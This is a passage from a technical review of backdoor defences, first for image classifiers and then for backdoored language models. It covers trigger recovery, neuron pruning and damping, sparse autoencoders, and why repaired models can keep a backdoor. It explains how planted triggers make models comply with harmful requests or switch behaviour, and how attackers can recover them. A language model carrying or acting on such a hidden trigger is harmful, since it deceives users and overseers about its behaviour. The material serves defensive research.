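Every defence lowered the twin's accuracy, and four harmed the twin more than they harmed the backdoored network. ABL is the extreme case because a twin has almost no poisoned examples to unlearn, so ABL unlearns clean ones.

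The loss from repairing a clean network matters most to someone who repairs a downloaded network as a precaution. If 1% of such networks have a backdoor, the expected loss from SAU is 0.99 × 2.70 + 0.01 × 1.39, or about 2.7 points, almost twice the reported loss. Running a detector first helps only if it seldom raises false alarms. In the researchers' own tests, Neural Cleanse's detector flagged 4 of 14 clean twins. Those four lost 2.8 to 3.7 points each when repaired, while networks that had a backdoor lost only 0.8 points.

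The last column may not measure only the effect of removing the backdoor, because the backdoored networks started 2.06 points below their twins. Xu and colleagues used networks without backdoors to test whether a lower start alone could produce a difference. Mislabelling 3% of the training images lowered the starting accuracy by 1.21 points and produced a difference of −0.65. Training on less data lowered it by 1.12 points and produced a difference of 0.25, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect of a lower start therefore depends on its cause, and the researchers report the tare beside the accuracy loss without using one to correct the other.

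A low starting accuracy also explains some repairs that seem to improve a network. BackdoorBench trains its WaNet, Bpp and IAD networks for 100 passes over the data but schedules the first cut in the learning rate for pass 100, so the cut never takes effect. These networks are undertrained, and fine-tuning completes their training. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised the accuracy of WaNet twins by an average of 1.84 points under that schedule, but lowered it by 0.78 points when the learning rate fell gradually. Swapping the schedules of the BadNets twins turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

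This casts doubt on one published result. Lin and colleagues reported that their repair method slightly raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 91.34% in the undefended networks to 91.70%. When Xu and colleagues ran the method on WaNet twins, it raised accuracy by 1.1 points under the faulty schedule and lowered it by 2.6 points under the gradual one.

### How much should the defender prune?

In Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the defender must decide how many neurons to remove. With the two-point limit on accuracy loss mentioned earlier, the method removed the backdoor from only 3 of Xu and colleagues' 14 networks and left an average ASR of 51%. Pruning a fixed 20% of neurons instead removed it from 5 of 8 networks, but lowered accuracy by 7.7 points and destroyed 2 of the 8.

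Shared neurons would produce this pattern, because a tight budget, unlike a fixed quota, protects them. But the experiment doesn't show that they caused it, because the researchers did not check which neurons the backdoor used.

BackdoorBench gets better results with a rule that no real defender could follow, because it requires the attacker's own trigger. It tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest ASR on that trigger, provided that accuracy falls by less than 10% of its original value. Xu and colleagues reanalysed the saved runs with a rule that ignores ASR and prunes as much as the same accuracy limit allows. Both rules removed the backdoor from all 11 BadNets networks, but the average loss in the twins rose from 2.49 points under BackdoorBench's rule to 6.44 under the other. On WaNet twins, it rose from 1.78 to 6.79.

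This is because a twin has no backdoor, so its ASR is already near zero. BackdoorBench's rule then chooses among thresholds based on random variation in the ASR, and often prunes very little. A defender who cannot see the ASR would prune up to the limit whether or not the network had a backdoor.

The size of the allowed loss seems to matter a lot. Xu and colleagues also trained three networks with BackdoorBench's attack recipe and applied the two-point budget. The method pruned nothing, and the attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

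### The backdoor region and alternative triggers

Even an accurate measure of how much a repair damages the network cannot show whether the repair is complete. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* and *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* concluded in 2024 that a defended model with a low ASR can retain a backdoor that an attacker can recover.

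In the re-activation study, the trigger's internal effect in defended models stayed similar to its effect in the original backdoored models. According to the study of superficial safety, people often later adapt defended models for other tasks.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* explains this persistence geometrically. It splits the network into a feature extractor φ, which covers everything up to the last layer before the output, and a final classifier g. The backdoor region for target class t is a set R of activations that g assigns to t:

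R ⊆ { z : g(z) = t }

The original trigger moves most images into this region. An alternative trigger is any other change that does the same. Such triggers should exist because the extractor compresses 3,072 pixel values into 512 activations, so many different images produce similar activations.

To find alternative triggers, the researchers first estimate the backdoor direction d. They subtract the average activations of clean images from those of the same images with the trigger, then scale the result to length 1. The search then works on one image at a time:

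1. Add a little random noise to a clean image x.
2. Compute −loss(f(x), t) + β · (φ(x) · d), where f is the whole network. The first term rewards the target label, and the second rewards activations that extend along d.
3. Change each pixel value by a small step that raises this score, staying within a fixed distance of the original image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 200 times.

The limit on each colour value is between 8 and 32 levels out of 255, depending on the experiment. The table shows how often each kind of trigger worked on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and then repaired with BAN or NAD.

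| Attack | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| IAD | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Most of the original triggers fell to about 10%, roughly the rate for the same patterns on clean networks, while the alternative ones still worked in 63% to 87% of cases. (The paper's introduction puts the figure above 90%, which these results do not support.)

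Fine-tuning did not reliably clean the networks even when the researchers knew the real trigger. They fine-tuned on images that carried the original trigger, paired with their correct labels. This stopped the original trigger in most cases, though not for IAD, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

### Do alternative triggers prove that the backdoor survived?

Small changes computed for a particular image, known as adversarial examples, can also push a network with no backdoor towards a chosen class. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* shows that the original triggers do nothing on clean networks, but it does not report how often the search for alternative triggers succeeds on them. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether a success rate of 80% after repair reflects a surviving backdoor, ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples, or both.

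The researchers are aware of this ambiguity. On unrepaired CIFAR-10 networks, a standard adversarial search that ignored d reached the target class 97% to 99% of the time for three of the four attacks, even with the tightest limit. They added the direction term to make the search use the backdoor, and the term did produce activations that aligned better with d.

Alignment with d is weak evidence when the trigger and the target class share neurons. In the second network, the trigger moves activations from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 4, 0), so d is (0, 1, 0). A clean target-class image gives (2, 2, 0), which also extends 2 units along d. A search can therefore raise the second term of the score by making an image look more like the target class. In the third network, where triggered and clean target-class images have the same activations, d is exactly the direction of the class. The researchers measured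 d in the last layer before the output, where triggers and target classes tend to have merged.

The definition of the region has a similar weakness. The paper first describes R as part of the set of activations that receive the target label, but later equates it with the whole set. Under the broader definition, the activations of every correctly classified target-class image are in the backdoor region, so being in the region means only that an image receives the target label.

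In a further experiment, moving the activations of 100 clean images along d raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to 90% at 60% of the trigger's usual shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. This confirms that d controls the output. But raising neuron A in network two would also produce the target label, even though the trigger does not affect A. Comparing d with the natural direction of the target class would show whether d has any special role.

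The researchers also tried to repair BadNets, WaNet and blended networks by fine-tuning them on images with alternative triggers and correct labels. The networks still gave those same images the target label 96% to 99% of the time. The researchers conclude that the backdoor region is too broad to remove one trigger at a time. Ordinary adversarial vulnerability could explain the result equally well, since brief fine-tuning on a fixed set of altered images rarely fixes it.

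A search without a target class cannot replace a directed one. When the researchers looked for any image change that caused an error, backdoored networks rarely misclassified images as the target class. For one WaNet network, only 1% of errors fell in that class, whereas the directed search succeeded every time. By contrast, Wu and Wang had found that most errors fell in the target class when they perturbed weights instead of images. A defender who finds no bias towards one class under image changes therefore cannot conclude that the network is clean.

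A single pattern that worked on many images would be stronger evidence, but the researchers leave that search to future work. The search would still need an unattacked classifier for comparison, because unattacked classifiers can have natural triggers of this kind, such as the patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak.

### What published evaluations leave out

Such comparisons are often missing. Abad and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. About 73% of the papers used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *BadNets* and blended triggers were the most common attacks, and few papers included tests of clean-label poisoning.

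The reported measures were also incomplete. Papers gave an attack success rate for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but gave clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%, respectively. Most papers did not discuss how the defence affects a network without a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, including some without any poisoning. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a defence called AIBD reduced average ASR to 0.0% when the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of the data, but average clean accuracy was 3.5%, so the networks were useless. For networks that had never had a backdoor, average accuracy was 39.6% after I-BAU and 82.4% after BadExpert, a method that mostly preserved accuracy but did little to stop the attacks.

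The defences' results on this dataset depended on the type of poisoning. NAD and PDB, a defence applied during training, cut the ASR of simple localised triggers to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, the defences that reduced ASR most left accuracy in single digits. The best compromise was an ASR of about 22% with an accuracy of 53%. A trigger that relies on the target class's own features could cause this conflict between removing the backdoor and keeping accuracy, but these experiments did not examine neurons.

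They also provide little evidence about pruning, because neither Fine-Pruning nor Adversarial Neuron Pruning was tested. The researchers used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge may understate what some can do. Another reason for caution is that ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences across ten repetitions of one *BadNets* experiment, although clean accuracy was stable for most.

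### A test for shared neurons

A test designed around shared neurons should report accuracy on the target class separately. Suppose a defence lowers the average accuracy of a backdoored ten-class network and its twin by 2 points each. TARE would show no difference between them. But the backdoored network might have lost 11 points on the target class and 1 point on each of the others, while the twin lost 2 points on every class. Only the class-by-class figures would suggest that the defence had removed neurons the target class needed.

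Researchers should take this measurement straight after pruning and again after any fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can restore the lost accuracy and hide the evidence that neurons were shared. They also need enough images for a precise estimate. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 test images of the target class, but about 4 points with 50, which is how many a defender with 500 CIFAR-10 images would have.

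Experimenters should test dirty-label and clean-label poisoning with the same trigger and network design, and report the results separately. Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned data, so experimenters should adjust the amounts until both backdoors work equally well before repair. Otherwise, a clean-label backdoor might seem easier to remove only because it started out weaker.

Experimenters should run the search for alternative triggers on both the repaired network and its repaired twin, with the same limits and number of steps. If the search succeeds 80% of the time on both, the result is no evidence of a surviving backdoor. If it succeeds 80% of the time on the repaired network but 30% on the twin, a surviving backdoor is the obvious candidate explanation. Because the twin has no backdoor direction, experimenters should also compare the two networks using a standard search that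 does not use d.

It is also useful to record which labels the altered images receive. When Dunnett and colleagues let an attacker optimise new perturbations against three repair methods, one method blocked the target label more often than the other two. But the share of images that kept their correct labels was similar for all three, so some of the images that this method kept from the target label received other wrong labels instead.

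Someone who has only the downloaded network cannot train a twin, because that requires the training data and recipe. Xu and colleagues found that a separately trained clean network of the same design and recipe can be used in place of the twin. The substitute's average error was between 0.1 and 0.7 points for fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and SAU, and between 1.6 and 6.8 points for Adversarial Neuron Pruning, Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and ABL. The error was larger for the last four because their results vary too much from one clean network to the next for a single substitute to be enough.

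## Neurons and attention heads in backdoored language models

A language model produces text, so its backdoor has a target behaviour instead of a target class. The trigger might make the model switch to French, insult the user or answer a harmful request. Most models can already do these things without a trigger, just as an image classifier can already recognise its target class. Backdoor training could therefore connect the trigger to the components that normally produce the behaviour, or it could create new ones.

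### Attention heads, MLP neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each token's position has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this list in two steps:

x′ = x + (output of head 1) + (output of head 2) + …

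x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention heads copy information from earlier positions. The MLP then processes each position separately, using neurons much like those in an image classifier. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a logit for every possible next token.

Only attention heads move information between token positions, so a trigger earlier in the prompt can affect the next token only through them. Almost any backdoor must therefore use some heads, whether or not clean inputs also need those heads.

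*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that some attention heads in backdoored BERT models, an older type used to classify text, attended far more to trigger tokens than to other tokens. Their attention was normal on clean inputs, so a defender who examined only clean text would miss them. Fine-pruning similarly misses a backdoor neuron in an image model if that neuron is also active on clean images.

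### Trigger heads and language heads

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied Gaperon, a family of mainly French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, the initial training on general text. One three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German.

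The researchers located the responsible heads by activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on English passages that end with the real trigger, and average each head's output.
2. Run it on passages that end with a fake Latin phrase of the same length.
3. In this second run, replace one head's output with its average from the first.
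4. Measure how much the change raises the log-probability of the first token of the correct French or German continuation.

They found the ordinary language heads in the same way but without a trigger. The first run used a passage in French or German, and the second used the same passage in English. For each test, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect.

They compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The sets {a, b, c, d} and {c, d, e, f} share two of six distinct items, so their index is 2/6, or about 0.33. For two lists of ten heads with s in common, the index is s/(20 − s).

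Across the models and languages, the index for trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which corresponds to three to six shared heads out of ten. In the 8B model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

Random lists are a weak comparison, because a few heads might have a large effect on almost any prediction. Other results make a specific link to language more plausible. The same heads stood out for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger. In five of six cases, the most strongly shared head in each model also had similar outputs for a trigger and for ordinary text in the same language, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80. In the sixth case, the similarity was 0.13. The head's outputs for French were much less similar to its outputs for German.

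To test whether the model needs the heads that appear on both lists, the researchers deleted them and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For German, deleting these shared heads raised perplexity more than deleting random heads did, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text, so the backdoor and ordinary German both depend on them. For French, deletion had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models other ways to produce it. Pruning the shared heads would then leave both ordinary French and the French backdoor largely intact.

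### A separate route with a shared exit

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8B model. They scored each output by its language difference, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. They then corrupted the trigger, restored one component's original activation and calculated

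recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (triggered − corrupted)

where each term is a language difference. A recovery of 100% means that restoring the component brings back the whole effect.

In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last position. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20% to 25%. The heads seem to assemble each Latin word and then combine the three words in a way that depends little on their order. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and at least 96% in four other orders, but only 69.8% when the words were reversed. Scrambling the tokens within and across words mostly disabled it.

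The signal then stays at the last position through layers 8 to 30. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers that read activations) to distinguish ordinary French from ordinary English. In most of the middle and late layers, the probes classified triggered activations as English, although the model was about to write French. They conclude that the signal is at right angles to the natural French direction. However, they found no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29, so the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that detectors of ordinary French miss the signal.

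The last-layer MLP turns the signal into higher logits for French tokens. It accounts for about 62% of the effect and processes triggered and natural French in the same way. The backdoor therefore has its own detector and a partly separate route, but it produces French through a component the model also uses for ordinary French. This resembles the late convergence in image classifiers.

The path has a bottleneck at the last position. Replacing the residual stream there with one from a corrupted run stopped the switch to French, whichever layer the replacement was made at. This was certain to happen at the last layer, because the model predicts the next token from that position alone. The result at layer 5 is more informative, because later heads could still have read the trigger from its other positions but did not restore the switch.

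Corrupting the bottleneck also damages normal output. When the researchers used random noise, 6 of 10 sample outputs broke down into repeated characters, code fragments, web-page tags or similar text. Replacing the trigger with common English words did less damage, but corrupting the last position could still produce nonsense. The researchers did not measure the damage systematically. The damage doesn't prove that the trigger and normal text share a direction, because the intervention replaces everything at that position, including the model's information about the rest of the prompt.

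The two Gaperon studies seem to differ on how much the French backdoor depends on shared heads. In one, the heads that clearly stood out for both the trigger and ordinary French were in layers 27 and 30. In the other, Kulumba and colleagues found the largest effects in the last MLP and the attention heads of layer 17. A Jaccard index counts heads without weighting them by their effects, so the shared heads may contribute little. That would also explain why deleting them had so little effect on French.

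### Can a backdoor be both sparse and shared?

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors that an attacker adds by fine-tuning an existing model. Removing about 3% of the attention heads reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 90%. The researchers also built a single vector from those heads. Adding it to one activation raised ASR to nearly 100% on clean inputs, and subtracting it lowered ASR to nearly zero on triggered inputs.

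The result shows that few heads are necessary for these backdoors, but not that the heads do nothing else. A backdoor can be sparse, meaning that it needs few components, and still share those components with clean inputs. For example, the ten strongest heads for Gaperon's German trigger make up 1% of the 8B model's heads, yet six of them are also among the strongest for ordinary German.

A good score on general benchmarks also does not rule out sharing. Deleting those six heads could damage the model's German while barely changing its average score on English tests. The most relevant test is whether the model can still produce the target behaviour when a clean input calls for it. For example, if the trigger makes a model refuse harmless requests, the repaired model should still refuse harmful ones.

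ASR can also exaggerate how well a repair worked. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reproduced the head-removal and vector results on two models, objects that the usual metric looks for one exact sentence. If the planted response is "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", a model that instead begins "We are sorry" counts as cured, although it still refuses whenever the trigger appears.

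The best case for separate components comes from Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*. They removed 0.42% of a model's components, which cut ASR from 100% to 0.4% and kept more than 99% of its general performance. Their method learns one mask for the backdoor and another for the clean model. Part of what it minimises, for each component u, is

α · m_clean(u) · m_backdoor(u)

This term penalises any component that both masks keep. The small overlap between the masks is therefore partly a product of the method and cannot count as independent evidence of separation. The preserved performance is better evidence, because it shows that the model could do without the removed components on the tests used. The method needs triggered examples, so it is a way to study a known backdoor, not to find an unknown one. (Researchers have used similar methods to find "safety neurons", which support refusals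 that nobody planted as a backdoor.)

### DeCNIP: searching for a trigger and damping neurons

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, a defence against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would refuse without the trigger. In the middle layers, the trigger moves the activations for a harmful request towards those for harmless ones, much as a triggered image moves towards its target class.

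The defence uses this similarity to search for a working trigger:

1. Start with three exclamation marks in front of a set of harmful requests.
2. Use gradients to find replacement tokens that should make the model's output more like its output on harmless requests.
3. Try a batch of random replacements from this list and keep the best.
4. Save the resulting string if it makes the model answer enough of the harmful requests, then repeat the search to find others.

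The strings the search finds are mostly gibberish unrelated to the attacker's phrase, but their average success rate was within about three points of that phrase's on every model. However, the search adapts a technique for making ordinary models answer harmful requests, so a working string does not prove that a model has a backdoor. The researchers also accepted a string only if it reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender would not know.

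DeCNIP next compares each MLP neuron's average activation with and without the recovered trigger. It marks a neuron as critical if the trigger changes the sign of its activation by a wide enough margin, or raises a positive activation by enough in both absolute and relative terms. With thresholds of 1 and 25%, a neuron that goes from 4 to 6 qualifies, because it rises by 2 and by 50%. The rule can therefore find a neuron that is also active on clean inputs. (The model's MLPs combine two sets of activations before producing an output, and DeCNIP applies the test to all three stages, leaving out the sign test where an activation function follows.)

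Finally, DeCNIP multiplies the weights of the critical neurons, about 0.1% of all neurons, by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. The table shows averages over four attacks. The HumanEval columns give the share of programming problems the model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after, recovered triggers | ASR after, original triggers | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
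| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 9.4% | 10.5% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 49.0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 74.8% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 80.8% | 79.2% |

For comparison, fine-tuning on safety examples left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 22.6%. On Llama-2 70B, DeCNIP reduced ASR from 56.5% to 7.3%.

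Damping the neurons was essential to these results. For one of the attacks, Li and colleagues varied how much of the critical neurons' weights they kept:

| Weight kept | Llama-3.1 ASR | Llama-3.1 HumanEval | Qwen3 ASR | Qwen3 HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 47.9% | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| 25% | 1.8% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 79.5% |
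| 100% | 86.5% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

Deleting the critical neurons, about one in a thousand, almost completely destroyed the models' ability to write code. This is strong evidence that the set includes neurons that clean inputs need. A repair can still be possible when the backdoor and clean inputs rely on the same neurons. Damping the critical neurons to a tenth of their normal weight left enough for coding but too little for the backdoor, much like capping neuron B in the three-neuron example.

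The test does not establish whether the sharing is specific to the backdoor. DeCNIP selects neurons with large changes in activation, and deleting an equal number of other highly active neurons might do similar damage. Li and colleagues also set the cut-offs separately for each model, and the table for Qwen3 shows how much a poor choice of damping could matter.

### Purifying a model without a trigger or a clean copy

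Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, first asked which of an attacker's weight changes carry a backdoor. They poisoned Llama-2-7B and then undid the changes in selected parts of the model. The backdoor still worked after they undid all the changes to attention, but undoing all the changes to the MLPs removed it.

The MLP changes were highly redundant. The backdoor survived when Li and Kim undid them in fewer than 12 consecutive layers out of 32, and even when they shuffled the changes between layers. When they also undid the attention changes in the same layers, four to six layers were enough to remove the backdoor. They conclude that the MLPs store the link between trigger and behaviour, while attention amplifies the trigger. They also claim that any single changed layer can activate the backdoor, but this is hard to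 reconcile with the fact that the backdoor disappears when 20 changed layers remain.

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* had also traced backdoors in smaller models to MLPs together with the vectors that represent the trigger's tokens. According to Li and Kim, the early MLPs were most important in that work, whereas in their own the backdoor was spread over many layers.

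If different backdoors change the same parts of a model, a defender can plant new ones to find where an unknown one is likely to be. Li and Kim's method does this in four steps:

1. **Plant practice backdoors.** Make six copies of the suspect model, and fine-tune each on clean examples plus examples of a different invented trigger and behaviour.
2. **Make matching controls.** Fine-tune another copy of the suspect model on the clean examples alone for each practice backdoor. Subtracting its weights from those of the poisoned copy leaves Δᵢ, the effect of practice backdoor i.
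3. **Score each MLP channel.** Add the average size of its six changes to a small bonus for changes that point in the same direction.
4. **Reset and retrain.** Give the highest-scoring channels new random weights in the suspect model, then fine-tune it on about 200 clean examples.

Both copies contain the suspect model's own backdoor, which largely cancels out in step 2, so the defender needs neither the backdoor's trigger nor a clean version of the model. If the attacker supplied only an adapter (a small set of weight changes added to a fixed model), the method instead sets the highest-scoring parts of the adapter to zero.

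The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over five attacks. It was necessary to reset 3% of MLP channels in the full model for the two 7B rows, and 8% for the 13B rows.

| Model and target behaviour | No defence | Fine-pruning, full model | Li and Kim, full model | Li and Kim, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, steer sentiment | 28.2% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-2-13B, steer sentiment | 52.4% | 17.9% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
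| Llama-2-7B, refuse requests | 82.0% | 45.6% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-2-13B, refuse requests | 87.7% | 61.8% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

The repaired models remained useful. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, the clean 7B model scored 6.3, the *BadNets* sentiment model 3.5 and the repaired full model 5.7. The attack had lowered the score considerably, so the recovery is partly due to fine-tuning that would have helped even without the reset.

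One test weakens the idea that the method works by finding a common direction of change. For a refusal backdoor, selecting channels only by the size of their changes reduced ASR to 10.3%, almost the same as the full score's 10.7%. Selecting them only by shared direction left it at 77.0%. Selecting by size evidently accounts for most of the reduction in ASR, while the bonus for direction raised average benchmark accuracy slightly, from 58.9% to 59.4%. Using more practice backdoors did lower ASR, which was 40.9% with only one.

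### Unlearning one backdoor can suppress others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether backdoors are linked. They used six models, each meant to contain up to eight backdoors. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

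To unlearn one backdoor, they briefly trained the model on ordinary text with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the examples. The text after the trigger continued normally, so the model learned to ignore it. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but unlearning the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. Training on clean text alone suppressed none of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result.

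The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception, because they usually survived when the researchers unlearned other kinds of backdoor. Unlearning the fixed-sentence backdoors did weaken some of the others, however. In Gaperon-8B, unlearning either of the language backdoors from pretraining removed the other and weakened the small-letters backdoor, which the researchers added later.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much unlearning a backdoor changed the activation of each head and MLP on a triggered input. They then calculated the distance between two backdoors by summing the absolute differences between these changes. If unlearning French moves three components by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and unlearning German moves them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 on the same input, the distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. When the distance was smaller, the ASR of the untargeted backdoor tended to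 be lower. The average rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B.

This correlation does not prove that similar changes cause the transfer. If unlearning German also stops the French trigger, activations on that trigger should return to normal and resemble those after unlearning French. A small distance could therefore result from the transfer. The profiles also record only how far each component moved, not in which direction.

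All eight triggers consisted of three uncommon words, so a model might learn to ignore any phrase of that kind, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. The backdoors would then share a way of detecting triggers, even if they produce their behaviours through different components. Testing the same behaviours with triggers of different lengths and forms would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Shared with clean behaviour or with other backdoors

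A component that a backdoor shares can hinder or help a defender, depending on what else uses it. If the model also needs it to process clean inputs, as with Gaperon's German heads or DeCNIP's critical neurons, deleting it harms performance on those inputs. If other backdoors use it, the defender can plant a backdoor of their own and use it to find or suppress the attacker's. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also found that known and unknown backdoors converge through shared pathways.

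A component can be shared in both ways. After resetting channels, Li and Kim fine-tuned the model to restore its fluency, so those channels may also have served clean inputs. Bouger and colleagues also used training to remove Gaperon's German backdoor, without deleting the heads needed for ordinary German. Training can weaken the link between a trigger and a component without removing the component, so it suits this kind of sharing better than pruning does.

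The results for attention heads are also more compatible than they first appear. Removing 3% of heads disabled the backdoors in *Backdoor Attribution*, yet undoing every attention change left Li and Kim's backdoor working. Removing a head deletes its whole output, including whatever it did before the attack, while undoing the changes restores its original weights and keeps it running. If an ordinary head already carries information about the trigger's words to later positions, a backdoor can depend on it without changing it. Removing that head would then stop the attack, but restoring its weights would not.

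No study has tried both interventions on the same backdoor, and the two groups used different attacks. A direct test would be to find the heads whose deletion stops the attack, then restore the original weights of those heads alone. If the attack continued, the backdoor would be using abilities that those heads had before the poisoning, and a defender who looked only for altered weights would miss those heads.

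## Replacing neurons with sparse features

Pruning or damping a neuron changes everything that depends on it. In network two of the three-neuron example, the most precise repair removed the trigger's direction and kept the target class's direction, but the defender had to know both in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model meant to find such directions from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, a defender can remove one feature from a polysemantic neuron and leave the others in place.

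### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers assumed that each activation vector x is roughly a sum of a few features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. An encoder calculates the feature activations from x, and a decoder uses them to rebuild x:

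f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b

The columns of W_d are the feature directions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero. Some newer SAEs instead keep only the k most active features. Bricken and colleagues gave their SAEs up to 256 times as many features as the layer had neurons. With so many features, countless combinations could rebuild the same x, and the preference for sparse combinations makes the problem solvable.

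The sparsity penalty can also separate a trigger from a class. In network two, a clean target-class image gives the activations (2, 2, 0) and a triggered image gives (0, 4, 0). If the SAE's features were the neurons themselves, the clean image would need two of them. With a class direction of (1, 1, 0) and a trigger direction of (0, 1, 0), each image needs only one feature, so the total penalty is lower. The encoder can calculate the class feature as ReLU(A) and the trigger feature as ReLU(B − A).

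| Image | Class feature | Trigger feature | Target-class score | Score without the trigger feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Triggered | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Removing the trigger feature stops the attack and leaves the clean image unchanged, even though both images activate neuron B. However, SAE training does not favour learning the trigger direction unless the training data contains triggered inputs. In the third network, both images give (2, 2, 0), so no set of features could separate them.

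Bricken and colleagues first tried to train networks whose neurons each represented one feature, but found that ordinary training works against this. For example, a neuron might be either on or off, with four equally common features that each predict a different next word. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it is on for two, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. An SAE avoids this pressure because it learns to rebuild activations, not to predict words.

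### Four types of feature in a backdoored model

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to compare dirty-label and clean-label backdoors. They planted both kinds in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets (news, film reviews and safety). The trigger was a rare word, a phrase or a style of sentence.

They ran a clean model (C) and a poisoned model (P) on clean inputs (C) and triggered inputs (T), which gives four conditions: CC, CT, PC and PT. With g for the logit of the target label minus the logit of the input's original label, the backdoor's total effect splits into three parts:

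g(PT) − g(CC) = trigger effect + weight effect + interaction

- **Trigger effect:** g(CT) − g(CC)
- **Weight effect:** g(PC) − g(CC)
- **Interaction:** [g(PT) − g(PC)] − [g(CT) − g(CC)]

For a dirty-label phrase trigger in Gemma-2-9B, the total shift was 18.7, of which the trigger alone contributed 0.5, the poisoned weights alone 0.0 and their interaction 18.2. A backdoor needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights, so a large interaction is close to guaranteed. Identifying the features that produce the interaction is more useful than showing that it is large.

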